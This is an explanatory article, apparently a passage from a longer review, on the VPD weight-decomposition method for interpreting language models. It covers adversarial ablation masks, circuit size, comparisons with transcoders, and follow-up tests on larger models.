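The adversarial search matters because random masks rarely come close to the worst case. Without it, training produced decompositions in which some permitted combinations made the reconstruction worse than random. VPD also penalises pieces that are important on many inputs, to discourage a single piece from combining unrelated functions.

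Of the 38,912 pieces available for the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, training used 9,972. On average, 205 of these had an importance above zero at each position in a text. The table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on the pieces alone. The last column gives the share of the original training that would have produced an equally good model.

| Pieces kept | Prediction loss | Equivalent training |
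|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each piece at strength g | 2.99 | 9.4% |

Removing every piece with an importance of zero raises the loss by 0.23, so the typical probability of the right token falls by about 20%. These pieces therefore still matter somewhat as a group.

Adversarial masks do far more damage. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can therefore still destroy the output.

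### Six pieces or 150

The choice of masks greatly affects how large a circuit appears to be. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces behind this prediction. When they only required the prediction to survive removing all the other pieces, they found a circuit of six pieces, which alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895. Random masks on the other pieces raised the probability further, to 0.969, but adversarial masks cut it to below 0.0005.

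When the search itself included adversarial masks, the circuit had 150 pieces, and the probability under adversarial masks was 0.443. The six pieces are enough to produce "her" on their own, but they do not suppress the routes that favour other words, a failure that a faithfulness test cannot detect.

An experiment on closing brackets offers some evidence that adversarial masks are informative, even if they create combinations that would never occur in practice. On the text "< u , v >", the model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Deleting one attention layer's output pieces from the full model cut this to 0.015. When the same pieces were deleted from the circuit, the probability was about 1 with everything outside the circuit removed, but 0.021 under adversarial masks. Only the adversarial test therefore agreed with deleting the pieces from the full model.

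Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects much of the literature on circuits. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model.

The bracket experiment also shows that working with weights still leaves the problem of choosing a replacement value, because deleting a piece sets its contribution to zero. The paper presents avoiding this problem as an advantage over activation patching. In the last attention layer, deleting all but one of the circuit's output pieces lowered the bracket's probability only to 0.498. Deleting the remaining piece essentially destroyed the prediction, probably because that piece sets the typical size of later activations. As with zero ablation of a head, the damage came from losing an offset that later layers rely on.

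### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternatives to VPD decompose activations instead of weights. One of these, the transcoder, is a separate network trained to imitate an MLP block with only a few units active at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four of the model's MLP blocks with either transcoders or VPD's active pieces. For a given number of active units, VPD increased the model's loss less than the transcoders did.

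Part of that advantage came from training VPD to match the final output, whereas standard transcoders learn to match each layer's activations. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, the best of them outperformed VPD. However, the performance of these transcoders depended heavily on how the researchers ran them. Some raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when each layer received clean input, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when the transcoders received one another's errors. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in all the conditions tested.

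The number of pieces VPD used also stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers varied the number available eightfold. Transcoders used nearly all the units they had, often by splitting one unit into several narrower ones. Partial masks discourage such splitting, because several near-copies of a piece would often be partly active together and make the output too large.

The standard transcoders were more consistent across runs than VPD. Pieces from two VPD runs with different starting values had average cosine similarities to their best matches of 0.48 for U and 0.52 for V, compared with 0.81 for single-layer transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, since a network may have many equally valid decompositions. But a claim that a particular piece is necessary is harder to interpret if another run would have produced a different piece.

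### Is a predicted importance a measurement?

A learned function predicts importance, so the importance values can be wrong. In VPD, this function is a transformer that reads the activations from every layer of the model being studied. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as that model has.

Training also checks low values of g more thoroughly than high ones. If g is too low, the masks damage the output and the penalty rises. But a piece with g = 1 always has a mask of 1, so training never removes it, and only the penalty on importance pushes its value down. A high g is therefore a prediction that the piece is necessary, and a separate knockout is still needed to confirm it.

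The SPD paper defends the approach by arguing that gradient estimates are often poor and that a function trained against actual ablations should do better. The VPD paper accepts that better prediction networks are needed. For its circuits, it fitted new importances to each prompt instead of using the general predictions.

### How strict the criterion should be

Full robustness to adversarial masks may be too strict a requirement. Suppose 10,000 inactive pieces each add noise to a logit, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01. With all of them present, the noise cancels. Random masks leave a typical error of about 0.3. An adversarial search can remove only the negative half, which shifts the logit by 50 and makes every piece seem important even though none does anything useful.

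Bushnaq and colleagues describe the same problem in theoretical models but have no complete solution. When they evaluate a decomposition, they use one set of masks for a whole batch of texts, so that the search cannot exploit the noise on a single text. They suggest requiring robustness only to the ablations that researchers are likely to perform. This is reasonable for editing a model, but it makes a component's importance depend partly on the intended use.

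The criterion is also stricter than necessary when several pieces form one mechanism. VPD masks each piece separately and groups them only afterwards, so it tests combinations that ablate pieces of the same mechanism by different amounts.

In the comments on a forum post also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a reader was concerned that the method favours pieces that matter on few tokens, whereas the circuits most worth understanding may be active on many. One of the researchers replied that VPD had found two pieces, active on nearly every token, that together direct attention to the previous token. The researcher conceded that the method would struggle to separate several circuits that are always active.

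### Larger models

The forum post describes the approach as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about, but an outside test was less encouraging. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied VPD to one matrix of Gemma-2-2B and asked a language model which of five text examples did not belong to a given piece. The language model answered correctly 20% of the time, which is chance, compared with 62% for the paper's own method.

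Poor tuning may explain part of the gap, since the VPD paper lists six settings that usually need adjusting for a new model. Cao and colleagues also tested single matrices, whereas the VPD paper decomposed all 24 together. Cao and colleagues' method worked on an 8-billion-parameter model, but they left out the penalties based on varied ablations after finding "mixed or negative effects". They train the active pieces only to reproduce the matrix's output when all the others are absent. The method therefore scales further but gives less evidence about which pieces are necessary.

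Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce computation in another way, by decomposing only what a model uses on chosen inputs. One unrestricted component per matrix holds everything else. For code in the web-styling language CSS, this took about 7% of the computation of VPD's full decomposition. In a 12-layer model, deleting the pieces that complete "import numpy as" with "np" removed that completion and hardly changed the model's predictions on other text.

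Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that redundancy remains a problem. If several mechanisms can each produce a behaviour, training may reproduce the output using only some of them, as in the example where either piece sufficed. The problem could be worse in their version because the unrestricted component absorbs whatever the chosen pieces leave out. But they note that full decomposition has not solved it either.
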